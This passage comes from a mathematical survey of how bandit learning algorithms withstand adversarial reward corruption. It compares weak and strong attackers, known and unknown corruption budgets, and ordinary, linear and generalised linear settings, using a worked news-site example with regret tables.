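The ten-arm attack on Tsallis-INF in the previous section works the same way. When one of K arms is better than each of the others by the same amount, a learner that cannot tell the arms apart loses 2C(1 − 1/K) on average. Tsallis-INF's regret is at most 2C plus terms that grow more slowly than C. Even the factor of 2 in this bound therefore cannot be improved for problems with many arms.

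Hiding the gap causes no regret on the altered rewards, because the altered arms are equal. Lykouris and colleagues found a different attack that does cause regret on the altered rewards, and it works on any learner whose clean regret is of order log T. Two arms have true means of 1/2 + Δ and 1/2, and the attacker lowers the better arm's mean to 1/2 − Δ for the first m rounds. A learner with logarithmic regret tries an arm that looks inferior only about log T/Δ² times in T rounds. Divide the run into about log T stretches, each twice as long as everything before it, and some stretch must contain only a constant number of those tries. The attacker chooses m so that the attack ends just as that stretch begins. With so few tries, the learner may not detect that the arm has improved, and it then loses about Δ in each of the next 2m rounds. It had gained at most about Δ·m on the altered rewards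 before that, so its net loss is still of order Δ·m, for corruption of about 2Δ·m.

This happens with a probability that does not shrink as T grows, but the proof guarantees a probability of only about one in a trillion, even with the most favourable values of Δ and the other parameters. The result is therefore important for the order of growth, while the hiding attack gives the usable numbers. The result is also compatible with the square-root bound for Tsallis-INF. That bound limits the expected regret against a fixed arm, and in this average, runs in which the learner gains from the altered rewards can offset runs with large losses.

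For the full news site, we can put upper and lower bounds on the corruption needed to promote Article C. Against UCB, the three-phase attack corrupts about 4,600 rounds. Against Tsallis-INF, a weak attacker can transfer a click from A to C in one round in eight and erase any click on B in the same rounds. This raises C's apparent click rate to 22.5% and lowers those of A and B to 17.5%. Tsallis-INF's regret bound then guarantees that it shows C to at least 94% of visitors on average. The attack's total corruption is 125,000. Inverting the bound shows that any weak attacker would need at least about 81,000 to do the same damage, which is about 189,000 lost clicks.

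## What robustness can achieve when the attacker sees the choice first

Random choices protect a learner only from an attacker who has to predict them. A strong attacker sees each choice before corrupting the reward, so it can use its whole budget in the rounds when the learner plays a particular arm. It can therefore shift that arm's observed average as far as it could if the learner played the arm on a predictable schedule.

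The effect is especially large for learners such as Exp3, which divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that arm. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* explains that one unit of corruption on an arm chosen with probability p then shifts that arm's estimate by 1/p. A weak attacker's change reaches the learner only with probability p, so the expected shift is one unit. A strong attacker can wait until the learner chooses an arm that had a 1% probability, then use one unit of corruption to shift that arm's estimate by 100.

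The fast and slow copies of arm elimination also stop working. Once the fast copy has dropped Article A, only the slow copy can show it, as long as the fast copy still has an article to show. The attacker can therefore erase the clicks on A whenever the slow copy shows it. The slow copy is ordinary arm elimination with slightly wider intervals, so misleading it takes corruption of order log T, however rarely it runs. BARBAR fails for a similar reason, because it plays an arm that looks bad only a few times in each epoch and the attacker can corrupt all of those plays.

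### Wider confidence intervals

Wang and colleagues studied a version of arm elimination for a known corruption budget. It needs no randomness, because its confidence intervals protect it by allowing for corruption. Lykouris and colleagues had already used such intervals against weak attackers, but Wang and colleagues proved a better bound and showed that it holds against strong ones.

Suppose for now that the learner knows C, and that every surviving arm has had n plays. The argument has four steps.

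1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of an arm's true rewards always lies within s(n) = √(log(2KT/δ)/n) of its mean.
2. The attacker can change the sum of an arm's rewards by at most C, so the average that the learner sees differs from the true average by at most C/n.
3. The learner drops an arm when its average trails the leader's by more than 2(s(n) + C/n). The best arm can never fall that far behind, so it survives.
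4. Once n reaches 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 8C/Δ, both s(n) and C/n are at most Δ/8. An arm with gap Δ then trails the best arm by at least Δ/2, which is enough for the learner to drop it.

An inferior arm therefore gets on the order of log T/Δ² + C/Δ plays. Each play loses Δ, so the arm adds about log T/Δ + C to the regret, up to constants. Over all arms, the regret is of order

KC + sum over inferior arms a of log T / Δ(a).

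The gap cancels out of the corruption term because the attacker's influence on an arm's average reward shrinks like 1/n after n plays, while sampling error shrinks only like 1/√n. Halving the gap quadruples the number of plays needed to overcome sampling error but only doubles the number needed to overcome the attacker. Lykouris and colleagues had treated the two alike and required on the order of (log T + C)/Δ² plays, which gives a corruption term of C/Δ per arm. For an arm with a gap of 0.01, that is on the order of 100 units of regret per unit of corruption, compared with 8 in the newer proof.

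### What the allowance costs

As in the earlier ten-arm example, a learner set up for a budget of C₀ loses clicks because of its allowance even when nobody attacks. An inferior arm then trails the leader by about Δ, so the learner cannot drop it until 2C₀/n is below Δ. That takes more than 2C₀/Δ plays, at a loss of Δ each. In a long enough run, the site therefore loses more than 2C₀ clicks on every inferior arm.

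The table shows this for the news site, assuming click rates of 30%, 20% and 10%, a million visitors, δ = K/T, and averages equal to their expected values. The last column gives the number of clicks altered in an attack that gets Article A dropped. The attacker erases every click on A and records a click for every showing of B, so that A's average is 0 and B's is 1. This takes about 1.1 altered clicks for each pair of showings, and the learner drops A as soon as 2(s(n) + C₀/n) falls below 1.

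| Budget entered (C₀) | Clicks lost with no attack | Altered clicks needed to get A dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 7,600 | 2,800 |
| 5,000 | 27,000 | 12,000 |
| 20,000 | 84,000 | 46,000 |

Once the site drops A, it soon settles on B and loses about 100,000 clicks in total. The budget of 20,000 is nearly useless, because the site loses 84,000 clicks even without an attack and would lose 100,000 by showing articles at random. In every row, the attacker can get A dropped by altering fewer clicks than the site loses without an attack.

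Robustness limits the damage when the attacker stays within the budget. With C₀ = 5,000, an attacker who erases 5,000 of A's clicks can delay the elimination of B and C, but the site's loss rises only from 27,000 to about 38,000.

The rule allows for C₀ units of corruption on Article A and another C₀ on its rival, but an attacker with a budget of C₀ must divide it between the two. Article A is therefore safe up to a total corruption of 2C₀. Beyond that, the protection ends abruptly, because arm elimination never brings A back once it has been removed.

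The allowance is also a problem when gaps are tiny, because the learner may spend the whole run trying to separate nearly equal arms. Wang and colleagues therefore also analysed versions that stop eliminating arms after a set number of plays and share the remaining rounds among the surviving arms. One version has regret of order √(KT log T) + KC regardless of the gaps, again for a known C.

### Hiding the best arm

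No learner can improve on order KC against a strong attacker. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) first proved this kind of bound for bandits whose options share features, in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Wang and colleagues prove the version for ordinary bandits with a simple example.

Suppose one of K arms always gives a reward of 1, the others always give 0, and the learner is not told which is which. Whenever the learner plays the rewarding arm, the attacker changes the 1 to a 0. With a budget of C, the attacker can do this C times, and the learner observes only zeros until the budget runs out.

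Now consider the first CK/2 rounds. More than half of the arms cannot each have had more than C plays, because there are not enough rounds. So at least half of the arms have had C plays or fewer. If the paying arm is one of them, the learner has found no sign of it and has missed at least

CK/2 − C = C(K/2 − 1)

units of reward. With ten arms and C = 1,000, it loses at least 4,000 in the first 5,000 rounds. The learner can't avoid this by choosing a clever order, since the zeros tell it nothing and the paying arm could be any of the K. Making the paying arm less valuable doesn't help the learner either. If it pays ε, each missed play costs less, but the attacker can hide it for C/ε plays.

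A weak attacker who tried this would have to change the best arm's reward in every round, even when the learner plays another arm. This would use up the budget after C rounds, by which time the learner would have lost at most C. BARBAT and Tsallis-INF keep the corruption term at order C against weak attackers. The best possible term against strong attackers is of order KC, so seeing the choice first lets an attacker do about K times as much damage with the same budget.

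### Protecting a learner that has to randomise

Arm elimination makes sense only when the arms' means are fixed, because an arm that is bad now might otherwise become good later. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting with two adversaries. The first fixes the rewards in advance, however it likes, and the second, the attacker, changes the reward of each arm after the learner plays it. The paper's example is a network that repeatedly chooses a route for its traffic. Delays vary in ways that no fixed distribution describes, and an attacker who detects which route the packets are taking can flood it.

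A learner needs randomness to cope with the first adversary, but the second can exploit that randomness. Exp3 estimates an arm's total reward by summing reward/p over the rounds in which it plays the arm, where p is the probability with which it chose the arm in that round. Corruption therefore does the most harm when p is small.

ExpRb, the algorithm by Yang and colleagues that Ma and Zhou later attacked, adds a bonus to some observed rewards before dividing by p. The operator enters a budget C₀, and for each arm, the algorithm records a value q that starts at 1 and follows the arm's lowest probability so far.

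1. If the learner plays the arm while p is at least q, it adds no bonus.
2. If p is below q, it adds a bonus of C₀(1 − p/q), up to a maximum of 1.
3. It then lowers q to p, or to (1 − 1/C₀)q if that is higher.

Suppose C₀ is 10, q is 0.1 and the learner now plays the arm with probability 0.098. The bonus is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and dividing by 0.098 adds about 2 to the estimated total. In general, a bonus below the maximum adds

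C₀(1 − p/q)/p = C₀/p − C₀/q.

These differences telescope as q falls, so the bonuses add up to about C₀/q. C₀ units of corruption could have lowered the estimate by at most this amount while the arm's probability was q or higher. If the probability drops too quickly for q to track it, the bonus is 1, which is at least as large as any change the attacker could make to that round's reward. The learner therefore doesn't seriously underestimate an arm as long as the attacker stays within budget.

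The bonuses also make arms look better than they are, so they cost something. Since 1 − p/q is at most log(q/p), the bonuses for one arm sum to at most about C₀ times the logarithm of 1 over its lowest probability. The algorithm keeps every probability above a floor, so this logarithm is of order log T. With C₀ set to the true budget C, the regret is at most of order

√(KT log K) + KC log T.

This is nearly the same as for arm elimination with a known budget, though the rewards can now follow any pattern. Yang and colleagues count the altered rewards as the learner's earnings, but switching to the true rewards changes the regret by at most C.

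They also showed why the learner needs to know that an attacker may exist. If a learner ignores the possibility of an attack and has regret of order √T on every two-armed problem, then for any β between 0 and 1/8, a budget of order T^(1/2 + 2β) is enough to drive its regret to order T^(1−β). With β = 0.05 and a million rounds, a budget of about 4,000 causes regret of about 500,000, ignoring constants. The proof uses ordinary random rewards with fixed means, so the result also applies to the news site. Yang and colleagues left open whether a learner must know the size of the budget or only that an attacker exists.

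### When nobody knows the budget

An operator who cannot estimate C could enter √(T/K) as the corruption budget, which is about 316 for ten arms and a million rounds. The corruption term is then of order K · √(T/K) = √(KT), the same order as the worst-case regret that no learner can avoid. Wang and colleagues use this choice as their baseline. The regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithms, if C is below the entered budget, but may be proportional to T if C is well above it.

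Their phased algorithm makes the change more gradual. The first phase lasts K rounds, and each later phase is twice as long as the one before. The algorithm uses only the current phase's rewards to decide which arms to drop. In the early phases it allows for corruption of √(T/K). Later it halves the allowance each phase, reaching a few units by the end of the run.

For ten arms and a million rounds, the allowance falls to 256, 128 and 64 in the phases that give each arm about 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 plays, if all ten arms survive. Suppose the true corruption is 100. The proof relies on the best arm's survival only until the allowance falls below 100, which first happens in the phase with an allowance of 64. By then each arm's average covers 4,096 plays, so 100 units of corruption can change it only slightly. If the learner drops the best arm in this phase or later, an arm at most 2 × 100/4,096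 ≈ 0.05 worse must remain. Losing the best arm therefore adds at most about 0.05 to the regret in each of the 918,000 rounds after this phase, or about 45,000 in total.

If the corruption is 200, the allowance falls below it one phase earlier, when the averages cover half as many plays. The surviving arm can then be at most about 0.2 worse, so doubling the corruption roughly quadruples the limit on the loss, to about 187,000.

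The general bound follows from the same calculation. Let L be the length of the first phase whose allowance is below C. The best surviving arm is then worse than the best arm by at most order KC/L. Because the allowance halves while the phase length doubles, and the allowance ends near 1, the remaining rounds number about C · L. Multiplying the two gives a loss of order KC². Adding the cost of testing the arms gives a total regret of order

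√(KT) + KC²,

up to logarithms and a smaller term in KC. The quadratic term appears because a larger attack can both do more harm to the averages and begin doing it earlier. Bogunovic and colleagues had already found the same contrast, with a corruption term linear in C for a known budget and quadratic for an unknown one. Wang and colleagues calculate that the earlier phased algorithm would have a term of K²C² if one applied it to ordinary arms.

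The other approach is to run about log₂ T copies of arm elimination, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and let a second algorithm learn which copy collects the most reward. The ideal copy has the smallest budget that is at least C, which is less than twice C. The second algorithm has to try copies with budgets that are too small or too large before it can favour this one, which adds to the regret.

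Each copy stops eliminating arms early, so a copy whose budget is near C has regret of order √(KTC), up to logarithms. Two existing selection methods, CORRAL (designed for choosing among bandit algorithms) and EXP3.P (a version of Exp3 with high-probability guarantees), then give different guarantees. The table compares them with the phased algorithm for ten arms and a million rounds, omitting constants and logarithms.

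| Learner | Regret bound | Clean regret here | Corruption at which the bound reaches T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased elimination | √(KT) + KC² | 3,200 | 316 |
| Selection by CORRAL | KC√T | 10,000 | 100 |
| Selection by EXP3.P | √(KC) · T^(2/3) | 32,000 | 1,000 |

(The clean regret for the two selection methods uses C = 1, since their bounds do not hold at zero.)

The CORRAL version never has the best bound of the three. The EXP3.P version has a better bound than phased elimination once C exceeds about T^(4/9), if K is constant, and its bound stays below T for some attacks much larger than √T. But it loses ten times as much as phased elimination when there is no attack.

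Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms on ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45 over 200,000 rounds. The attacker used Jun and colleagues' method until a budget of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 ran out. When the budget was known, the wide-interval algorithms had sublinear regret, while the fast and slow copies did poorly under attack. When it was unknown, phased elimination did better than the fixed budget of √(T/K) if there was no attack, but only the two selection methods had sublinear regret at a budget of 9,000.

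These results go well beyond what the theorems explain. For this problem, √(T/K) is about 141, and even the EXP3.P bound exceeds the number of rounds once C is above about 340. The successes at C = 3,000 and above show only that these learners withstand one attack that was not designed for them. An attack designed for them might need much less corruption.

### Learning quickly limits robustness

The quadratic term follows from the general attack on fast learners, so it is not specific to phased elimination. The attack makes the target look best and requires total corruption of about the learner's clean regret. Suppose a learner that does not know C has regret of order T^α + C^β on every problem, for some α between 1/2 and 1.

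1. With C = 0, the bound says that the clean regret is of order T^α.
2. Corruption of order T^α is therefore enough for an attacker to cause regret proportional to T.
3. At that level of corruption, the bound allows regret of order T^α + T^(αβ). This must be at least proportional to T, so αβ ≥ 1.

Therefore, β must be at least 1/α. A learner with clean regret of order √T needs β to be at least 2, and phased elimination achieves this. By the same argument, a bound of the form T^α · C^β requires β to be at least 1/α − 1, and both selection methods meet this limit.

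If the clean regret is a power of log T, no β is large enough. Corruption of the same order would make the regret linear in T, while the bound would still be far smaller than T. A bound like BARBAR's, with a small clean term plus a multiple of C, is therefore impossible against a strong attacker if the learner does not know the budget.

This is consistent with the wide-interval algorithm's regret bound, in which corruption adds only KC, because that bound describes a different learner for each budget. A learner set up for a budget of C₀ has clean regret of order KC₀, in addition to the usual regret from learning. Its regret grows linearly with C₀ only because the operator accepts higher clean regret each time the budget goes up. Once C₀ is fixed, a large enough attack can make the learner fail.

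The operator can use this to choose how much clean regret to exchange for protection. Entering C₀ = T^α/K gives regret of order T^α for all attacks up to that size, apart from logarithms. For larger attacks, (KC)^(1/α) is already more than T, so the regret cannot exceed it. The bound is thus

T^α + (KC)^(1/α)

for every C, without the learner knowing C. Wang and colleagues note that their lower bound leaves room for such learners. With α = 1/2, T^α is 1,000 at a million rounds. With α = 3/4, it is about 32,000. This is the order of both the clean regret and the corruption that is enough to ruin the learner, so the attack becomes more expensive only as the learner becomes slower. Ma and Zhou observed the same pattern from the attacker's side, since their attack gets cheaper and plays the target more often as the victim's regret rate improves.

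Against weak attackers, the best robust algorithms guarantee that the corruption needed grows in proportion to the damage. Against strong attackers, this guarantee holds only up to a corruption budget that the operator has chosen by accepting higher clean regret. Beyond that budget, an attacker may need little more corruption to cause damage proportional to T. If a learner has clean regret of order √T, an attacker can do this with total corruption of about √T, which is a vanishing fraction of the number of rounds.

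The table compares the two adversaries for ordinary bandits with random rewards, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last two rows also leave out factors of K.

| | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible corruption term, known budget | C | KC |
| Corruption term in the best bounds above, unknown budget | C | KC², with clean regret √(KT) |
| Most corruption a learner can withstand with clean regret of order log T | T | log T |
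| Most corruption a learner can withstand with clean regret of order √T | T | √T |

Knowing the budget helps most clearly when C = √T. A learner that knows the budget can keep its regret at order K√T, up to logarithms. A learner that doesn't know it, and whose regret is of order √T without corruption, can suffer regret proportional to T. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) draws the same contrast for a wider class of bandits. Its algorithm needs only an upper limit on C, but setting that limit too high increases the regret bound.

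This also partly answers Yang and colleagues' open question. A learner that does not know C can keep its regret sublinear if C stays below a limit chosen in advance, such as T^(3/4)/K. No single learner can do so for every sublinear budget. If its regret without corruption is sublinear, an attacker can make its regret linear with a budget of about that size, which is also sublinear.

Not knowing the budget can also increase regret in the weak game, but by much less. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who learns what price to charge, and proves such an increase even when the attacker fixes all changes in advance. The proof concerns guarantees that hold with probability at least 1 − 1/T, and the clean regret at issue is only of order (log T)². Against a strong attacker, not knowing the budget increases regret by a power of T.

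## How the price changes when options share features

A news site with thousands of articles cannot test each one thousands of times, but it can learn about an article from others like it. A linear bandit describes each arm by d numbers, its feature vector x, and assumes that the arm's mean reward is

θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

All arms share the same parameter θ, which the learner has to estimate. Suppose each article has two features (d = 2), which measure how much it is about sport and how much it is about politics, and θ = (0.2, 0.1). Then 20% of visitors click on a match report with features (1, 0), 10% click on a budget story with features (0, 1), and 15% click on a piece about stadium subsidies with features (0.5, 0.5).

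In a linear contextual bandit, the available feature vectors change from round to round, usually because they also describe the visitor. Yahoo's front-page algorithm worked this way.

Sharing features also spreads the effect of an attack to other options. If the attacker erases every click on match reports, the learner's estimate of θ₁ falls towards zero, and its estimate for the stadium piece falls towards 5% even though that article's clicks are untouched. Standard algorithms are again easy to steer. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) cites an attack that makes a linear contextual learner take any action the attacker chooses in T − o(T) rounds, at a cost that grows only logarithmically.

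### Spreading the plays over the features

When the set of arms is fixed, a learner can still use elimination with wide intervals. Bogunovic and colleagues' robust phased elimination algorithm does this against a strong adversary. Each epoch has three steps and a length of roughly m, about twice the length of the previous epoch.

1. The learner picks a small set of arms, of a size roughly proportional to d, that together reveal θ as accurately as possible. Statisticians call this an optimal design.
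2. It plays each of these arms at least about m/d times, so C units of corruption can shift an arm's average by at most about Cd/m.
3. It fits θ to the averages, which can shift the estimate for any arm by at most about √d times as much. It then drops every arm that trails the leader by more than this allowance plus the usual sampling error.

Corruption can therefore leave an arm in play that is worse than the best by about d^(3/2)·C/m. The next epoch lasts about 2m rounds, so m cancels and each epoch adds regret of order d^(3/2)·C. With K arms and a known budget, the total is of order

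√(dT log K) + d^(3/2)·C·log T.

If the learner does not know C, the bound gains the C² term familiar from ordinary arms.

The proof's constants are too large for practical use. With five features and a million rounds, they allow about 1.5 million units of regret per unit of corruption. Bogunovic and colleagues used much smaller constants in their simulation, which had five features, 50 arms, 40,000 rounds and an attack budget of 150. Robust phased elimination had similar average regret to standard linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. But in the worst two of ten runs, the standard learners' regret kept growing linearly, while the robust learner's levelled off.

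Elimination needs a fixed set of arms. On a site where every visitor brings new feature vectors, the learner may never see the same arm twice, so it has no fixed arms to eliminate.

### Giving uncertain observations less weight

He and colleagues solved the contextual case by changing how much the learner trusts each observation. Their starting point is OFUL, which applies UCB's optimism to linear rewards. It estimates θ by least squares and keeps a d × d matrix Σ that records how much it has observed in each direction. The uncertainty of an arm is

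u(x) = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x),

which for separate arms is about 1/√n after n plays. The learner plays the arm with the highest value of (estimated mean) + β·u(x), where β is large enough for the intervals to be correct.

He and colleagues' version, CW-OFUL, multiplies each observation's term in the least-squares fit by a weight

w = min(1, α/u(x)),

where x is the arm it has just played and α is a threshold. Observations on unfamiliar arms therefore count for less, whether or not an attacker has touched them. The effect on the regret follows in five steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

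1. Changing the reward of arm x by c shifts the estimated mean of any arm y by at most |c|·w·u(x)·u(y).
2. Since w is at most α/u(x), the shift is at most α·|c|·u(y). Later observations only reduce the uncertainty, so this limit continues to hold.
3. All the altered rewards together shift the estimate for y by at most αC·u(y). Ordinary noise shifts it by about √d·u(y). With α = √d/C the two are equal, so intervals about twice as wide as usual are enough.
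4. The regret in each round is at most 2β·u(x), with β now of order √d. In rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to at most about √(dT).
5. In rounds with reduced weight, u(x) equals w·u(x)²/α. The sum of w·u(x)² is at most about d however long the run is, because each observation leaves less to learn. These uncertainties therefore add up to at most d/α = √d·C.

Multiplying both sums by β gives regret of order

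d√T + dC.

Without the weights, a false reward on an unfamiliar arm could shift the estimates by a constant multiple of u(y). The learner would have to add C itself to β, and the corruption term would grow like C√T. Over a million rounds, each unit of corruption would add at least 1,000 units of regret.

For ten features and a budget of 1,000, α is about 0.003. An observation on an arm with uncertainty 0.5 then has a weight of about 0.006, so any click there, false or genuine, counts for less than a hundredth of a click at full weight. The learner therefore needs on the order of C/Δ plays to rule out an arm with gap Δ that shares no features with the others. Each play loses Δ, so the total loss is about C. With d such arms, it is about dC.

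The bound holds against a strong adversary when the budget is known. When all gaps are at least Δ, He and colleagues also prove a bound of order d²/Δ + dC. If the budget is unknown, the operator has to guess a limit and faces the trade-off described in the previous section. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extends the weighting to rewards that are not linear in the features and to problems with several decisions in a row, again with a corruption term that adds to the regret.

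### The number of features as a discount

The bound implies that an attacker needs a budget of at least order D/d to cause large damage D. The factor d reduces the budget the attacker needs, and Bogunovic and colleagues proved that no learner can remove it. Their proof uses d arms that share no features, only one of which gives a reward. The attacker hides that arm exactly as in the example for ordinary bandits.

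The amount of corruption an attack needs depends on the number of features, regardless of the number of articles. Because articles share features, one altered click affects the estimates for many of them, but the genuine clicks on all of them help correct the error.

The table assumes a site with 1,000 articles, a million visitors and damage of 200,000. The middle column gives the largest budget an operator can enter while keeping the guaranteed loss to at most 200,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives a budget large enough to cause this damage to any learner on some problem, by hiding the only kind of article that earns a reward.

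| Features (d) | Budget the guarantee covers | Budget that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19,000 | 50,000 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 8,300 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 4,100 |
| None shared (1,000 separate articles) | 170 | 400 |

If ten features determine the click rates, attacking a site that uses them takes about a hundred times as much corruption as attacking one that treats every article separately. However, increasing the number of features from 10 to 100 to improve the predictions reduces the corruption budget that the guarantee covers by a factor of 19, partly because the clean term d√T also grows.

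Varied visitors can protect a learner that does not know C. Bogunovic and colleagues studied a greedy learner, which always plays the arm with the highest estimate and never explores on purpose. They assumed that random variation in the feature vectors gives it information in every direction at a rate of at least λ₀ per round. After t rounds, C units of corruption can then shift its estimate of θ by at most about C/(λ₀t). Summing over t gives a regret bound of order

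(√(dT log(dT)) + C log T)/λ₀,

even against a strong adversary. The proof that unknown budgets are costly relies on a learner that stops playing arms that look bad, and here the visitors keep forcing it to gather the missing evidence. The discount is still at least d, though. Feature vectors have length at most 1 in this model, so λ₀ cannot exceed 1/d.

Bogunovic and colleagues also tested this on film ratings, offering 30 random films in each of 20,000 rounds. The greedy learner and the standard versions of UCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from attacks with a budget of 150, but stronger attacks than the ones they tried might exist.

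### Attackers who commit before the choice

Shared features reduce the corruption budget an attacker needs, but by less when the attacker is weak. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) proved in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that the best possible regret for a known budget C is of order d√T + dC against a strong attacker and d√T + √d·C against a weak one, up to logarithms.

Their algorithm is another form of phased elimination. It draws every arm at random from the optimal design instead of playing each arm a set number of times. If an epoch has m rounds and the attacker changes the reward of one arm by 1, the estimate for another arm shifts by h/m, where h depends on both arms. The design ensures that |h| is at most d and that its average over the random draw is at most √d. A strong attacker can wait for draws with a large |h| and shift an estimate by up to dC/m, while a weak attacker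 must choose the corruption before the draw and can shift it by only about √d·C/m on average.

If every arm has its own feature, h is d when the two arms are the same and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1. This is why the weak attacker got no reduction in the corruption it needed against the best learners for ordinary bandits. The factor √d appears when the features of many arms partly overlap.

With ten features, a million rounds and damage of 200,000, the budget the guarantee covers rises from 19,000 to about 60,000 if the attacker must commit first. The operator gets this benefit only by randomising. Liu and colleagues proved that every deterministic algorithm, including CW-OFUL, has regret of at least order dC even against a weak adversary, because the attacker can predict the arm.

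If the weak attacker's budget is unknown, the learner can run copies of CW-OFUL with different budgets and use an existing method to choose among them. He et al. note that this gives regret of order d√T + dC.

### When θ itself changes

Routes through a network share links, and the delay on a route is the sum of the delays on its links. Choosing a route is a linear bandit problem in which θ lists the link delays, which may change in any pattern. In an adversarial linear bandit, an adversary chooses a new θ each round, and regret compares the learner with the best fixed arm. An attacker may also falsify the observed reward.

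Falsified rewards are a separate problem because they need not be consistent with any value of θ. For example, an attacker can change the reported delay of one route without changing the reported delays of other routes that use the same links.

Against a weak attacker with a known budget, Liu and colleagues obtained the same rate as for fixed θ. Against a strong one, their clean term was √d times too large. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* removed that factor. For K arms and a known budget, its algorithm has regret of order

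√(dT log K) + dC,

up to logarithms.

False rewards on rarely played arms have an outsized effect on Exp3. To prevent this, the algorithm gives each arm i a radius r(i), which can only grow, and divides each observation by the radius of the arm just played. Changing a reward by c then shifts the estimate for arm i by at most 3|c|·r(i), whichever arm the learner played, so the total shift is at most 3C·r(i). When the algorithm sets its probabilities, it adds a bonus proportional to r(i) to cancel the possible damage. It increases the radii only as much as necessary, which keeps the regret the bonuses add at order dC.

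The theorem gives all its constants, so we can check when it becomes useful. With ten features, 1,000 arms and a failure probability of 5%, the bound at a million rounds is about 1.9 million even without corruption. This is barely below the largest possible loss of 2 million, since rewards range from −1 to 1. At a billion rounds, the clean term is about 81 million and each unit of corruption adds about 1,560, so an operator who wants to guarantee a loss of at most 200 million can allow for a corruption budget of about 76,000. The order D/d is the best possible, but the amount added per unit of corruption is more than a hundred times the bare factor of 10.

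### Rare clicks and heavy tails

Click rates must lie between 0 and 1, but a linear formula can give values outside that range. A generalised linear bandit applies a fixed increasing function to θ·x. In the logistic version, the click rate is 1/(1 + exp(−θ·x)).

The logistic curve is steep near a click rate of 50% and almost flat near 0. Where it is flat, large differences in θ·x change the click rate only slightly, so the learner can infer little about θ from clicks. The number κ measures the worst case and equals 1 divided by the smallest slope over all arms and parameters that the learner considers possible. The slope at click rate p is p(1 − p), so κ is about 100 if click rates can be as low as 1%, and about 1,000 if they can be as low as 0.1%.

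*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* adapts He and colleagues' weights to this problem. The adversary is strong and the learner has an upper limit on C. For clicks, the regret is at most of order

d√V + d²κ + d(1 + κ)C,

up to logarithms and taking C to be at least 1, where V is the sum over the rounds of the variance of the best arm's reward. With d = 10, κ = 100, a million visitors and constants set to 1, the first two terms add up to at most 15,000. A guarantee of losing at most 200,000 clicks then covers a budget of only about 180, compared with 19,000 in the linear case.

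It isn't clear whether an attacker can gain this extra factor of κ. The paper proves that every learner has regret of at least order dC in the worst case, without the κ. It proves a lower bound of order κC only for its own algorithm, on a problem with two arms. The better arm gets clicks from half of the visitors and the worse one from about 1 in κ. The attacker erases the few clicks on the worse arm, so a budget of C is enough for about κC plays of that arm.

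Making a bad arm look even worse harms the learner because the zeros push the arm's estimate onto the flat part of the curve, where the learner treats each observation as carrying almost no information. Its uncertainty about the arm hardly shrinks, and because it is optimistic about uncertain arms, it keeps choosing this one. Whether another algorithm could avoid the factor κ is an open question, so the minimum cost of damage D for the best possible learner lies somewhere between order D/(dκ) and order D/d.

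Noise with occasional extreme values also weakens the guarantee. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, assume only that the average of |noise|^(1+ε) is finite, for some ε between 0 and 1. Against a strong adversary with a known budget, their corruption term is of order

d·T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε)))·C.

When ε = 1 (finite variance), this is again dC. When ε = 1/2, it is larger by a factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 at a million rounds, so the guaranteed minimum cost is a tenth of D/d. The algorithm also has sublinear regret guarantees when C is unknown.

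### Small gaps and the shape of the action set

In a linear bandit, a poor arm may be worth playing only because it quickly shows which of two nearly equal arms is better. Regret can therefore be far below the 1/Δ that ordinary bandits require, where Δ is the gap between the two arms' mean rewards. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, Zhao and Tan (2026) asked whether such informative arms also make a learner more robust to corruption.

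In this setting, the attacker shifts the parameter vector θ before the learner chooses an arm, so rewards always remain linear in the arms' features. The size of a round's corruption is the largest change to any arm's reward. The learner is not told whether rewards are random, corrupted or fully adversarial, and regret is calculated from the shifted rewards.

With finitely many arms, the clean regret of their algorithm depends on the cost of gathering information, c*, and grows like c*·log K·log T. The corruption term, however, is of order

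√(C·d·log K) / Δ^(129/256),

where Δ is the smallest gap. They proved that some dependence on the gap is unavoidable. Even on problems where c* stays constant, an attacker with a large enough budget can force regret of at least order √(C/Δ) on every learner, as long as this is below √T. The remaining difference between the two powers of Δ is tiny: for a gap of 0.001, it amounts to a factor of less than 1.03.

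Informative arms therefore make learning easier without making attacks on regret correspondingly harder. When regret is measured on the true rewards, the bound gains a term of 2C, which dominates when the damage is large. With ten features, 1,000 arms and damage of 200,000, the minimum corruption C is about 97,000 for a smallest gap of 0.2 and about 65,000 for a gap of 0.001, leaving out constants and terms that do not grow with T. The number of features therefore barely reduces the corruption needed by an attacker who can only shift θ.

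When there are infinitely many arms, the shape of the set also matters. A corruption term of order √C·log C is still possible if an arm's gap grows at least in proportion to its distance from the best arm, but it may not be otherwise. Zhao and Tan constructed a two-dimensional problem on which an attacker with C = √T can force regret of order C^(2/3). At a million rounds, C is 1,000, so C^(2/3) is 100, compared with about 32 for √C.

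The table compares the corruption terms and the resulting minimum costs for damage well above the clean regret, omitting constants and logarithms. Where the learner knows the budget, the last column gives the largest budget under which a loss of at most D can be guaranteed.

| Problem | Attacker commits | Budget | Corruption term | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed or changing θ | After the choice | Known | dC | D/d |
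| Linear, fixed or changing θ | Before the choice | Known | √d·C | D/√d |
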